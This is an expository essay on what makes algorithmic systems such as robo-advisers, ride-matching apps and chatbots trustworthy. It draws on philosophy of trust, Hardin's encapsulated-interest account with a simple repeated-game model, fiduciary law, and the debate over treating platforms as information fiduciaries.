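# Trustworthiness as a Design Target for Algorithmic Systems: Definitions, Formal Conditions and Measurement

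## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A person, institution or product is trustworthy if it deserves the trust that others place in it. Philosophers, political scientists and lawyers have studied trustworthiness mainly between people. Computer scientists have since applied the idea to algorithmic systems that the public uses, such as chatbots, ride-matching apps and recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees. Most users cannot inspect these systems, and the companies that run them have their own aims, so following an app's recommendation carries a risk similar to that of following advice from a financial adviser or a doctor.

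### A trusts B to do X

Trust is one party's expectation that another will take its interests into account in some matter, where the first party stands to lose if the expectation is wrong. The qualification "in some matter" is important. The political scientist Russell Hardin wrote the relation with three parts, "A trusts B to do X", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* follows him in treating this as the usual form, since people rarely trust anyone completely. The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes the same point in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* Someone asked "Do you trust elementary school teachers?" can sensibly reply "To do what?" O'Neill might trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

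Trust in software is also specific to a task. A person can trust a map app to find a quick route without trusting it to keep her movements private, or trust a chatbot to tidy the grammar of a letter without trusting it to judge whether a mole is dangerous. The question "Is this app trustworthy?" therefore has no answer until somebody specifies what the app is being trusted to do.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* records two objections to treating the three-part form as basic. Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers without any task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love, noting that nobody analyses Antony's love for Cleopatra as love for some particular purpose. The dispute matters less for apps, which people mostly use to get something done, though someone who talks to one chatbot about everything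 may come close to trusting it without any particular task in mind.

Whatever A trusts B to do, B has to be competent and willing to do it, and A has to accept some risk that B will fail. Past some point, checking replaces trust, as when a driver recalculates every fare the app quotes.

Trust is A's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of B, namely whatever makes A's expectation correct. B can be trustworthy even if nobody trusts B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified, in one sense, when A has good evidence for it, and well-grounded when B is trustworthy, so trust can be justified without being well-grounded.

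Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, found that AI researchers use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute of the trusted party and for the truster's impression of that attribute. It is safer to call the impression "perceived trustworthiness", because the two can differ a great deal.

### Two cases where they come apart

The American brokerage Charles Schwab offers a robo-adviser, a program that invests clients' savings automatically. From March 2015 to November 2018, it told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much of each portfolio stayed in cash, and it advertised the service as free of advisory and hidden fees. According to *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the company's own data showed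 that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. Schwab moved the cash to an affiliated bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients. Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Clients had handed over their savings, and what the company told them gave them no reason to worry. The problem was what the company had set up the software to do, since the findings do not describe a malfunction.

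The NHS COVID-19 app, launched in England and Wales in September 2020, shows the opposite mismatch. It used randomly generated ID numbers to alert users who had been near another user who logged a positive test (*Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App*). *To Use or Not to Use a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* found that mistrust of the government was the main reason among people in Wales who would not use a contact-tracing app. Focus group members in *Public attitudes towards COVID‐19 contact tracing apps* feared surveillance, and some of the worry seemed to rest on a mistaken belief that users would be able to identify infected people around them. In the survey behind *The relationship between trust and attitudes towards the COVID-19 digital contact-tracing app*, conducted after the launch, 49% of about 1,000 respondents had the app, 26.4% did not intend to download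 it and 8.1% had deleted it.

Yet the app seems to have done a lot of good. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* estimates that its contact tracing averted about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in the first year, though the uncertainty is wide (450,000 to 1.4 million cases and 4,600 to 13,000 deaths). However, some people who never installed the app had reasons other than distrust. The app also did not serve every user every time, because some people stayed at home for ten days and lost income after incorrect alerts. It served people on the whole, and part of the benefit went to those whom its users would otherwise have infected.

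Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, give the standard names for these mismatches. Overtrust is confidence in a system that does not warrant it, and undertrust is rejecting a system that is safe and reliable. Calibrated trust, a term they take from the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See, is confidence that matches what the system can and cannot do.

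### Reliance

People also depend on things they do not trust. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) quotes the philosopher Annette Baier's example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used them as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. They relied on Kant. Reliance means acting on a prediction that something will behave in a certain way, without assuming anything about its motives or duties, so people can rely on alarm clocks, shelves and the weather.

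Most philosophers think of trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Baier says it is the other party's goodwill. Katherine Hawley argues that it is commitment. In her example, a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers. I rely on the colleague, but I have no grounds to feel betrayed when there are no leftovers, because nobody promised me any. Other theorists add no extra factor and treat trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low. Critics object that this leaves no difference between trusting and merely relying.

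People can rely on an algorithm without trusting it. A shopper who has learned that the top three results on a shopping site are paid placements, and scrolls past them, relies on the site to behave predictably but does not trust it to rank products for her benefit. A video feed can also reliably keep people up past midnight, night after night, without being trustworthy.

Engineers and regulators tend to treat reliability as one of many properties that make up trustworthiness. *Update Opacity* (2026) cites a definition from the International Organization for Standardization, the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", whose list of properties includes accuracy, availability, privacy and reliability. A system that fails on these will usually fail its users too. But a shopping assistant could do well on all four and still steer buyers towards whichever seller pays the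 highest commission, because none of the four requires it to take the buyer's interests into account.

### What a designer can change

A company can try to increase trust through persuasion, such as by giving its chatbot a warmer voice, putting a reassuring page in the settings menu, or publishing the number of satisfied customers. Any of these may raise trust without changing the system, but trustworthiness changes only when the system or its operator behaves differently.

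For this reason, O'Neill thinks "more trust" is a bad aim and prefers more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill notes that misplaced trust has no value to the people who place it, though it can be very valuable to those who deceive them. Persuading people to trust a bad system therefore does more harm the more it succeeds. Haritz and colleagues similarly argue that communication about an unsafe or poorly understood AI system produces unjustified confidence.

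Schwab, for example, had two honest remedies, to hold less cash in the portfolios or to tell clients what the cash was costing them. Telling clients would have left the portfolios unchanged and probably lowered trust, but it would still have changed how the operator behaved. The NHS app is harder to classify. Where people misunderstood what it did, it was reasonable to try explaining it better, and that kind of persuasion brings trust closer to what the facts support.

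The same distinction affects measurement. If trust scores rise after a redesign, the designer does not yet know whether the system has improved or only its presentation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that perceived trust can be an inaccurate measure because users may misjudge how trustworthy a system is. O'Neill makes the same point about opinion polls, and adds that evidence of actual trustworthiness is hard to get because untrustworthy people must hide their untrustworthiness for it to work. Surveying more people does not solve this problem, since large numbers of people can be wrong, as O'Neill says in response to the claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be.

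### How a system learns from behaviour, and for whom

Many of these systems adapt to each user based on what the user does. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, describe this process as a loop common to video sites, hiring tools and ride-matching apps. The software presents a video, a scored list of job candidates or an offer of a ride. The user responds by clicking, skipping, interviewing or accepting. The software then updates its estimate of what the user is like and uses it to choose what to show next.

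As a simple example of the revision step, suppose a video site allows for only two kinds of user: cooking fans, who click on a cooking video 80% of the time, and everyone else, who click 20% of the time. The site starts by giving a new user a 50% chance of being a fan. One click raises that probability to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%. If she had skipped the second video, it would have fallen back to 50%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, as does the model by Cen and colleagues. Commercial systems fit far larger statistical models, but they also treat behaviour as evidence about the person.

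Almost anything can count as a response, including a star rating or dwell time, the number of seconds a post stays on the screen. Uber can learn from the rides a driver cancels. With chatbots, the response may be a thumbs-up or the conversation itself, and the operator can train the next version to produce more answers like the ones that scored well. The resulting changes may reach other users months later, but not the person who gave the feedback.

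Two features of the loop matter for trust. First, the software records what people do, which is only indirect evidence of what is good for them. A click on a cooking video may come from hunger, boredom or an accidental tap. Second, an estimate of the user does not settle what to do with it. A site that knows a user is 94% likely to be a cooking fan could show her the best recipes it has, or the recipes with the most expensive advertisements. Someone other than the user normally chooses the objective.

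The operator of an algorithmic system is the company or body that builds or deploys it and controls what it is optimised for. Cen and colleagues therefore give the user and the platform separate payoffs, which are numbers for how well each does out of an interaction. These payoffs can partly overlap. YouTube viewers want good recommendations, and YouTube wants that too because it keeps them watching, but YouTube also wants to make money, which viewers may not care about.

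Often another party pays, usually an advertiser. Practice Fusion sold medical records software that showed doctors alerts about treatment while they worked. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and the drug company's marketing department helped design it. Practice Fusion admitted to taking kickbacks. The doctors who used the software had reason to think they were getting unbiased medical information. The patients had the most to lose, although they did not use the software themselves. Job candidates are in much the same position as these patients when an employer uses a hiring tool.

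In "A trusts B to do X", B might be the program or the company behind it, and philosophers disagree about whether a program can be trusted at all. A designer who wants users' trust to be correct has three questions to answer. The first is what trustworthiness consists of. Hardin finds it in the trusted party's own interest in keeping a relationship going, while the law imposes a duty of loyalty on people such as trustees and lawyers, whatever their interests. The second is what formal condition on a system's behaviour would capture the idea precisely enough to check. Cen and colleagues propose κ-trustworthiness, which concerns whether users do well enough without having to outwit the algorithm. The third is how to find out whether users think the condition is met, as Schwab's clients might well have said it was.

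## Trust as encapsulated interest: an account from political science

People often trust someone because that person has something to lose by letting them down. Hardin (2002) builds on this observation in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, arguing that I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue and therefore have your own reason to look after my interests. In Hardin's words, you "encapsulate" my interests in yours, so the account is called encapsulated interest.

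### The argument step by step

Suppose a woman has taken her car to the same garage for eight years. She needs working brakes and does not want to pay for unnecessary repairs. The mechanic can help or harm those interests, and she cannot check most of the work. But the mechanic values her custom and wants to keep it, and so has a selfish reason to do honest work for her. In Hardin's sense, she trusts the mechanic if she believes all of this, and the mechanic is trustworthy towards her, at least with her car, if it is true.

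Without a risk of harm, there would be nothing to trust the mechanic about. Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, says it is pointless to speak of trust when the other party is acting at gunpoint, because there is almost no risk of default. Without a continuing relationship, the mechanic would not have this kind of reason to serve the customer's interests. A tourist whose car breaks down outside the same garage will never come back, so the mechanic could overcharge the tourist without losing repeat business.

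Trustworthiness of this kind therefore depends more on the relationship than on the person's character. Hardin points out that if it were a matter of character, and you trusted someone whom I distrusted, one of us would have to be mistaken. If it depends on encapsulated interest, we could both be right, as the regular customer and the tourist might be about the mechanic. Similarly, a ride-matching company has more to lose by overcharging a commuter who books twice a day than by overcharging a visitor who will delete the app when they leave.

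Hardin allows that you may violate my trust, and that I may be well aware of this. In trusting you, I believe only that you have a strong interest in not violating that trust.

B usually has such an interest because B wants to keep the relationship going. But the sociologist Karen Cook explains in *Trust in Society* (2001) that B may also identify so closely with A that A's welfare matters to B directly, as a child's does to its mother. The definition excludes pure altruism, where B helps A only because it is the right thing to do, though Cook thinks that many apparent cases look more like encapsulated interest on closer analysis.

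Wanting a relationship to continue gives an operator a reason to serve the user only if serving her is what keeps her, and this condition needs more careful checking for apps than for mechanics. The operator of a video feed may want her to come back tomorrow and find that the surest way is to keep her watching past midnight. A dating app user who finds a partner no longer needs the app. In both cases, the operator can value the relationship without having a reason to give the user what she came for.

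### When honesty pays

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how strong the operator's reason has to be. It follows the usual pattern of a repeated game, in which the same parties meet many times and each can react to what the other did before.

Suppose the operator of a ride-matching app gets a chance to exploit a rider, say by quoting her an inflated fare that she will probably accept. Exploiting her brings in a one-off gain of G. If she keeps using the app, the operator also earns v from her in each later period. The operator discounts later income by a factor δ per period, so v is worth δv today if it arrives in one period, δ²v if it arrives in two, and so on. An exploited rider leaves for good with probability ρ, while a rider who is treated honestly stays.

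The future income from a rider who stays is worth

vδ + vδ² + vδ³ + … = v·δ/(1−δ).

An honest operator keeps all of this. An exploitative operator gains G but keeps the future income only with probability 1−ρ, so it expects G + (1−ρ)·v·δ/(1−δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

G ≤ ρ·v·δ/(1−δ).

The left side is the temptation, and the right side is the future income that the operator should expect to lose by giving in to it. (κ-trustworthiness also concerns long-run payoffs, but the user's and not the operator's.)

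Let G = 30, v = 5 and δ = 0.9. The future income is worth 5 × 0.9/0.1 = 45. If every exploited rider leaves, the operator would give up 45 to gain 30, so it has reason to be trustworthy. If half of the exploited riders stay because no other app covers their part of town, the expected loss falls to 22.5, which is less than the gain of 30, so exploiting riders is profitable. With these numbers, the operator has reason to be trustworthy only if at least two-thirds of exploited riders would leave.

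The threshold stays the same if the operator gets the same chance in every period. Exploiting the rider every time is worth (v+G)/(1−δ(1−ρ)), counting the present period, while never exploiting her is worth v/(1−δ), and comparing the two gives the same inequality. If exploiting her once is profitable, exploiting her every time is more profitable. When half of the exploited riders stay, never exploiting is worth 50, exploiting once 57.5, and exploiting every time about 64.

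The probability ρ is the chance that the rider notices the inflated fare multiplied by the chance that she leaves if she notices. If 40% of riders notice and 80% of those leave, ρ is 0.32 and the expected loss is only 14.4. Schwab's robo-adviser clients had no reason to leave over the cost of holding cash while they did not know about it.

The other quantities matter too. A company that is short of money, or whose owners are about to sell it, cares less about later income. If δ is 0.8, the right side is only 20 even when every exploited rider leaves. G can also be very large. Hardin gives the example of selling your house in return for twenty years of monthly payments when no court would enforce the contract. Even people in a good continuing relationship cannot trust each other with exchanges of that size. By the same reasoning, a customer's repeat business is not enough to keep an app honest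 when it holds her life savings.

### What Levi and Cook add

Much cooperation depends on more than the relationship between two parties. Karen Cook and the political scientist Margaret Levi worked with Hardin on a long research project on trust, supported by the Russell Sage Foundation. The introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?*, a book from that project, lists two changes of emphasis among the project's main results: the shift from trust to trustworthiness, and the idea that trust is only one of many sources of cooperation, which Cook, Hardin and Levi had developed in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005).

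*Whom Can We Trust?* argues that institutions are generally the best defence against untrustworthy people. When a state enforces agreements fairly, strangers can start with small risks, learn about each other, and turn to the law if things go wrong. Groups can also build such defences themselves. The Maghribis, who traded over long distances in the Middle Ages, set up rules and procedures for dealing with one another, and a trader who cheated was likely to lose status and friends as well as income.

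In the model, arrangements like these add to the expected loss on the right side of the inequality. When half of the exploited riders stay, that loss is 22.5, which is less than the gain of 30. If each rider who leaves persuades one other rider, whom the operator had treated honestly, to leave, the expected loss doubles to 45. Alternatively, a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 100 would add 10, bringing the total to 32.5. Either change would make the expected loss greater than the gain.

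It is less clear that the result is still trust. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Political Economy of Trust* (2009), builds on the encapsulated-interest account but worries that if institutional incentives explain everything, it is hard to talk meaningfully about trust. A rider who counts on the fine relies on the regulator at least as much as on the company.

Cohen (2023), in *Trust as an intrinsic good, moral reason to trust*, quotes Levi's view that trust is "neither normatively good nor bad" and disagrees, because Cohen thinks trusting people shows respect for them as moral agents. *Whom Can We Trust?* agrees with Levi and recommends a healthy scepticism towards public officials, and enough transparency for citizens to act on it. Users of an app could reasonably take the same attitude to the company behind it.

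### Can citizens trust a government?

Hardin concluded that trusting the government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most people in a large modern society. Faulkner (2018) quotes this conclusion in *Finding Trust in Government* to dispute it.

The conceptual difficulty is that encapsulated interest requires a relationship that the trusted party wants to maintain, and nobody can have vast numbers of these, as Hardin says in *Internet Capital*. A tax official responsible for a million people has no particular wish to stay on good terms with each of them, and few of them could choose to pay their taxes elsewhere. The epistemological difficulty is that most citizens know too little about officials to judge what is in the officials' interest. If Hardin is right, surveys that ask people whether they trust the government must be measuring something other than trust.

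*Whom Can We Trust?* describes a responsive, fair, competent and benevolent state as reliable "and even trustworthy". Despite the apparent conflict, at least the epistemological half of Hardin's claim is compatible with this description, because a government can deserve trust even if most citizens are in no position to know that it does.

Faulkner rejects Hardin's conclusion because he thinks trust need not involve calculating interests. If we have agreed to meet in a café, I predict that you will come, but I also think you ought to, because you know I am waiting there. Citizens can likewise hold officials to what their role requires without knowing what each official stands to gain.

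A company with a hundred million users faces some of the same difficulties as a government, since its staff will never know most of those users. However, the conceptual difficulty is smaller for the company, because its software can keep track of every user and the company loses income whenever one leaves. Size alone also does not affect the inequality, because an operator that exploits all hundred million users multiplies both its gain and its expected loss by a hundred million.

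Riders face almost the same epistemological difficulty in judging the company. The company can estimate G, v, δ and ρ fairly well, but a rider knows none of them. In 2004 Hardin was already pessimistic about online relationships, arguing that they are usually too narrow for people to learn much about each other unless they also have a relationship offline. Hardin suggested that where people cannot judge for themselves, a third party might certify someone's competence or even guarantee their performance.

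### The objection from goodwill

Philosophers have raised several objections to the account, which are easier to assess using the example of one ride-matching app in two cities. In the first, the app handles nearly every ride. In the second, it has five rivals, and most riders keep several apps on their phones.

If Baier is right that trust requires the other party's goodwill, encapsulated interest is not enough. On such views, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I do not trust you if I merely depend on you to act in your usual self-centred way, even if I fully expect you to do so. The woman who counts on her mechanic's wish for repeat business would then be relying on the mechanic without trusting. Faulkner, who cites Karen Jones for a similar view, holds instead that when I trust you, I expect you to treat my reliance on you as a reason to do what I am relying on you to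 do. The mechanic's reason, however, is future income.

Hardin accepts that people sometimes trust others because of their moral commitments or character, but thinks encapsulated interest is far more common. Hardin also argues that most rival theories of trust are really theories of trustworthiness, since they describe what makes a person reliable rather than what the truster believes. Cook's version of the account allows for some goodwill, because caring about someone's welfare is one way of having an interest in it.

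In the city with six apps, riders need little goodwill from the company as long as they notice when it treats them badly. Goodwill would matter mainly for things they cannot see, such as a fare formula that rounds every distance up. It would matter much more in the city where the app dominates, because few exploited riders can leave. Baier therefore seems to be right that self-interest leaves out something these riders need. However, they have little evidence of whether the company has goodwill, since a company without any could easily use a caring tone in its app's messages.

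### Esteem

Hardin's mechanic already has a reason to do honest work when the customer drives in. In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) says that the act of trusting can itself supply a reason. For Pettit, trusting someone in the rich sense means showing them that you rely on them and expecting this to give them more reason to prove reliable. This can work through the wish for esteem. Trusting someone shows that you think well of them, and if they care about your good opinion, they will not want to lose it.

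The encapsulated-interest account can explain much of this. A wish for esteem is an interest, so the model could include it as an extra disincentive to exploiting the rider. The order of events is harder to explain, because in Pettit's case trust comes first and helps to produce the trustworthiness that justifies it.

Pettit doubts that this mechanism can support trust between people who know each other only through the Internet, and it seems even weaker for an app. In the city where the app dominates, booking a ride is no sign of a good opinion, since riders have little alternative. In the city with five rivals, choosing the app is a better sign, but it may only mean that the fare was the lowest. In both cities the booking goes to a server, and usually nobody is there to feel flattered by it. The company's staff may care what the press and the public think of them, and that could restrain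 them, but the restraint would come from concern for the company's general reputation rather than from the rider's act of trust.

### Unequal power

Farrell and Knight (2003), in *Trust, Institutions and Institutional Evolution*, studied industrial districts, areas where many small firms cooperate closely in production. They suggest that when power relations between the firms change, trust and cooperation change too.

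The encapsulated-interest account gives a reason to expect this. If you depend on me much more than I depend on you, I lose little if our relationship ends, and you are unlikely to end it, so I may have no reason of my own to look after your interests. In the model, dominance lowers ρ. The city where the app dominates corresponds to the case in which half of the exploited riders stay and exploitation is profitable.

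But dominance also affects v, which complicates the picture. A dominant app can charge more and so may earn more from each rider. If v is 8 instead of 5, the right side of the inequality is 36 even though half of the exploited riders stay, and honesty pays again. The opposite can happen in the city with six apps, where competition keeps profits low. If v is 3, the right side is 27 even if every exploited rider leaves, so the operator does better by taking the 30. Market share alone therefore does not tell us whether an operator has reason to be trustworthy. (The riders of the dominant app may not feel very well served in either case, since the extra profit that keeps the company honest comes out of their fares.)

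Weaker parties also do not seem to protect themselves by withholding trust. Researchers writing in Time report four experiments in which people with less power trusted more. Negotiators in a weak position saw their partners as more trustworthy than negotiators in a strong position did, and players with little power in an investment game handed over more money. If app users behave the same way, the riders with the least protection may be the most trusting.

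An outside body can sometimes change the balance of power without creating trust. Levi, Matthew Moe and Theresa Buckley give an example in Hardin's edited volume *Distrust* (2004). The US National Labor Relations Board could not overcome the distrust between unions and employers, so it tried to even out their power in negotiations. A regulator could do something similar by making it easier for riders to switch apps, which would raise ρ.

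### Is it only prediction?

The philosopher Lawrence Becker argues that trust based on beliefs about interests is only knowledge and power. If I know what you want and what you would lose by cheating me, I can predict what you will do, and saying that I trust you adds nothing.

Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks this oversimplifies, and borrows an example from Hardin. If I hold a gun to your head, I have power over you and know you have an overwhelming interest in obeying me. Yet I am not trusting you, because I am too certain of your interests.

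The example shows that a person can have knowledge and power without trust. It does not show that trust is more than a prediction, because people also make uncertain predictions about the weather. A better reply is that encapsulated interest is a special kind of prediction. Kant's neighbours could predict his habits, but his reasons for keeping to them had nothing to do with the neighbours. The mechanic, by contrast, has a reason to do honest work that depends on what happens to this customer.

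Even so, Hardin's account seems incomplete. Faulkner classes it as "predictive trust" and contrasts it with "affective trust", which includes the thought that the other person ought to do what they are trusted to do, and which that person can betray. Cohen objects that when trust is only an expectation, the trusted party has no part in it and may not know about it. Like Hawley, Cohen bases trust on commitment instead. The trusted party may make the commitment openly, by promising, or implicitly, by taking on a role such as doctor.

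The two kinds of trust can also interfere with each other. Faulkner warns that measures to make people more predictable may weaken affective trust, and cites O'Neill's argument that institutions set up to ensure transparency often undermine the trust they were meant to restore.

In the city with six apps, a rider may reason that the company would lose too much by cheating her. If her estimate is roughly right, this prediction may be all she needs to book a ride. In the city where the app dominates, the same reasoning may lead her to expect an inflated fare. When the company charges one, her prediction is correct, so she has no grounds for complaint on a purely predictive account. Most riders would still feel that the company had wronged them. To justify that complaint, they would have to point to something the company owed them because of, for example, a promise it had made or a duty that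 came with its role.

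## Loyalty in fiduciary law, and whether platforms and chatbots owe it

Some roles carry a duty to look after another person's interests, even when doing so does not benefit the person in the role. Suppose a trustee manages a six-year-old's inheritance. The child cannot move the money elsewhere and will not understand the accounts for years, so on Hardin's view the trustee may have little reason of her own to manage it well. The law deals with this by making her a fiduciary, someone who must use entrusted power for another's benefit. Lawyers, company directors and investment managers are also fiduciaries, and some legal scholars would add the companies behind social networks and chatbots.

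### When the duties arise

A patient usually cannot tell whether she needs an operation. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) points out that without a fiduciary duty to patients, an unethical physician could talk them into costly treatments that did them no good.

Drawing on legal scholarship, Lange (2026) explains in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a fiduciary relationship requires one party to have discretion over interests that matter a great deal to another person, who cannot adequately protect herself. The party with discretion must also have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in that person's interest, and she must reasonably rely on this. Discretion and dependence alone are not enough, since an employer has power over employees without being their fiduciary.

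A trustee owes fiduciary duties from the moment she takes up the role. In less typical cases, courts look at how the relationship developed in practice. A man who has managed his elderly neighbour's savings for ten years might be her fiduciary, even though neither ever used the word.

Fiduciaries owe loyalty, care and, in many relationships, confidentiality. Loyalty means acting for the beneficiary and avoiding conflicts of interest and unauthorised profit. Care means doing the work competently and obtaining the information it requires. Confidentiality means not disclosing or exploiting what the beneficiary reveals. Scholars classify these duties differently, and Lange lists good faith and candour instead of confidentiality. Care and loyalty roughly match the competence and willingness that any trusted party needs.

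### The no-conflict and no-profit rules

Lawyers usually divide loyalty into two rules. Under the no-conflict rule, a fiduciary must not act where her own interest, or a duty to someone else, may conflict with the beneficiary's interest. Under the no-profit rule, she must not keep a profit she made from her position. The beneficiary can waive either rule, but only by giving informed consent.

*Keech v Sandford*, an English case from 1726, shows how strict the rules can be. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it in his own name. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, even though the child arguably lost nothing by his taking it. The judge admitted that this might seem hard on the trustee, the only person barred from taking the lease, but thought it obvious what would happen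 if trustees could benefit from failed renewals.

In Lange's modern version, a trustee puts trust money into a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong is in the basis for her decision, not its outcome.

Traditional trust law requires a trustee to act in the sole interest of the beneficiary, so once the beneficiary shows an unauthorised conflict, the court does not consider whether the deal was fair. The trust-law scholar John Langbein, in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005), argued for a best-interest standard instead. A trustee who also gained from a deal could then defend it by showing that it was the best course for the beneficiary. American company law is already closer to this standard, since a director who sells land to her own company can often defend the sale if the price was fair.

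### An adviser paid by the seller

Suppose an adviser owes fiduciary duties to a client who asks where to invest $100,000. Fund A charges 0.5% a year and pays the adviser nothing. Fund B charges 1% a year, and its manager pays the adviser 3% of what her clients invest. The adviser recommends Fund B without mentioning the $3,000 she will receive.

The adviser breaks the no-conflict rule by giving advice while she has an undisclosed stake in the answer, and she breaks the no-profit rule by keeping the money. The client is probably harmed too, since the higher fee costs her about $500 in the first year. But perhaps Fund B holds better investments and leaves the client richer than Fund A would have. The adviser is still in breach under the sole-interest rule and has to give up the $3,000, whereas under the best-interest rule she has a defence if she can show that Fund B was the better choice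 for this client.

The strict rule makes more sense given how little the client could prove from her returns. Suppose luck alone makes the difference between the two funds' yearly returns vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Averaging over n years reduces that noise to 5/√n points, so she would need 400 years of returns to bring it down to 0.25 points, half the difference in fees. She could never show from her returns that the advice had cost her money, but a single bank record would show that the adviser took the commission.

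The no-profit rule also lowers the ride-matching company's expected gain from exploiting a rider. When half of the exploited riders stayed, the company gained 30 per exploited rider and lost an expected 22.5 in future income. A one-in-four risk of having to hand back the 30 would cut the expected gain to 22.5, making exploitation no more profitable than honesty. A one-in-ten risk would cut it only to 27, which still exceeds the expected loss, so having to give back the profit is a weak deterrent where detection is rare.

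The adviser could have told the client about the commission and the cheaper fund and asked for her consent. That would normally satisfy the law, but the client would know only that the adviser had a reason to favour Fund B, not how far that reason had influenced the advice.

Software can have the same conflict of interest as a human adviser. Practice Fusion's opioid alert did, because the seller of the recommended product had paid for the advice.

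### Balkin's argument for information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, thinks the law should treat many digital companies as fiduciaries of their users. He presented the idea in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) as a way to protect privacy without violating the US First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The argument starts from doctors, lawyers and accountants, who learn a lot about their clients. The law restricts what they may do with that information, and Balkin calls them information fiduciaries. *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes a definition of an information fiduciary as someone who, because of a relationship with another person, has "taken on special duties with respect to the information they obtain".

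Balkin then explains that professionals owe these duties because their clients depend on them and are vulnerable to them. A patient who wants help with a drinking problem has to tell the doctor about it, and afterwards cannot track what the doctor does with the information.

The next premise is that users are in a similar position with digital companies. Balkin and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain argue in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* that these companies have become indispensable, collect a great deal of data about users, and can monitor users much more closely than users can monitor them. Balkin (2020) adds in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* that the companies use the data to predict and control what people do, and sell other businesses access to those people.

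If similar relationships call for similar duties, the companies should owe their users confidentiality, care and loyalty. The duties would also "run with the data", so a company that shared its users' data would have to make sure that the recipient was equally trustworthy and bound by the same legal duties. On this view, a map app could not take a restaurant's money to send a driver past it and then call that the best route.

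The comparison with professionals also supports the constitutional argument for limiting what companies do with data. A rule that stops a company from passing on data might count as a restriction on speech, but few people think a doctor has a free-speech right to publish a patient's records. If the company is a fiduciary too, a court could uphold similar limits on it.

The argument seems weakest on whether platforms undertake to act for their users. A lawyer agrees to act for the client, whereas a social network offers a place to post photographs. Balkin says that digital businesses often claim to respect their users' interests, and a legislature could impose the duties without any such claim. But the case for doing so would rest on users' dependence and vulnerability, which do not usually make somebody a fiduciary, as the employer's example shows.

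### Khan and Pozen's objections

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) and summarised it in a symposium post. Pozen called the idea "flawed—likely beyond repair" in *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019).

One objection is that a duty of loyalty to users would leave directors with deeply divided loyalties. The directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and Khan and Pozen argue that what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for shareholders.

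Andrew Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that this objection confuses two fiduciaries. The company would owe duties to users, while its directors would still owe duties to shareholders. Delaware, where these companies are incorporated, requires directors to keep the company within the law even if breaking it would be more profitable. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock have shareholders and also owe fiduciary duties to investors when they act as investment advisers. Balkin also considers the two sets of duties fully consistent. Tuch's reply seems right. Directors would have to put users first wherever the law required the company to do so, which is the reverse of what Khan and Pozen feared.

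The objection about advertising is harder to answer. Only advertisers pay Facebook, so it has little economic incentive to put users first. Khan and Pozen doubt that a duty of loyalty could change this without dismantling advertising based on users' behaviour, a step Balkin had ruled out.

Tuch points out that strong self-interest is often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties and does not rule them out. A duty of loyalty would be unnecessary for people who were never tempted to put their own interests first. If the duty did force fundamental changes on these companies, Khan and Pozen ought to welcome it, since they want such changes. By 2020, Balkin was writing that the fiduciary model would transform existing business models.

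However, neither reply settles how strict the duty should be. If it is as strict as the adviser's, a platform would need each user's informed consent to choose posts for the advertising revenue they bring in. According to Khan and Pozen, surveys suggest that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that the company collected data to classify their interests, so users seem far from able to give such consent. If the duty forbids only serious betrayals, most advertising could continue, but loyalty would mean much less than it does for a trustee.

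Khan and Pozen also question the comparison with professionals. A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but Facebook could run a communications network without tracking people across the Internet. In their view, Facebook has simply chosen to require the data in exchange for its service. This argument is stronger against a social network than against some other systems. A map app needs the driver's location, and a chatbot cannot give useful advice about a rash until the user describes it.

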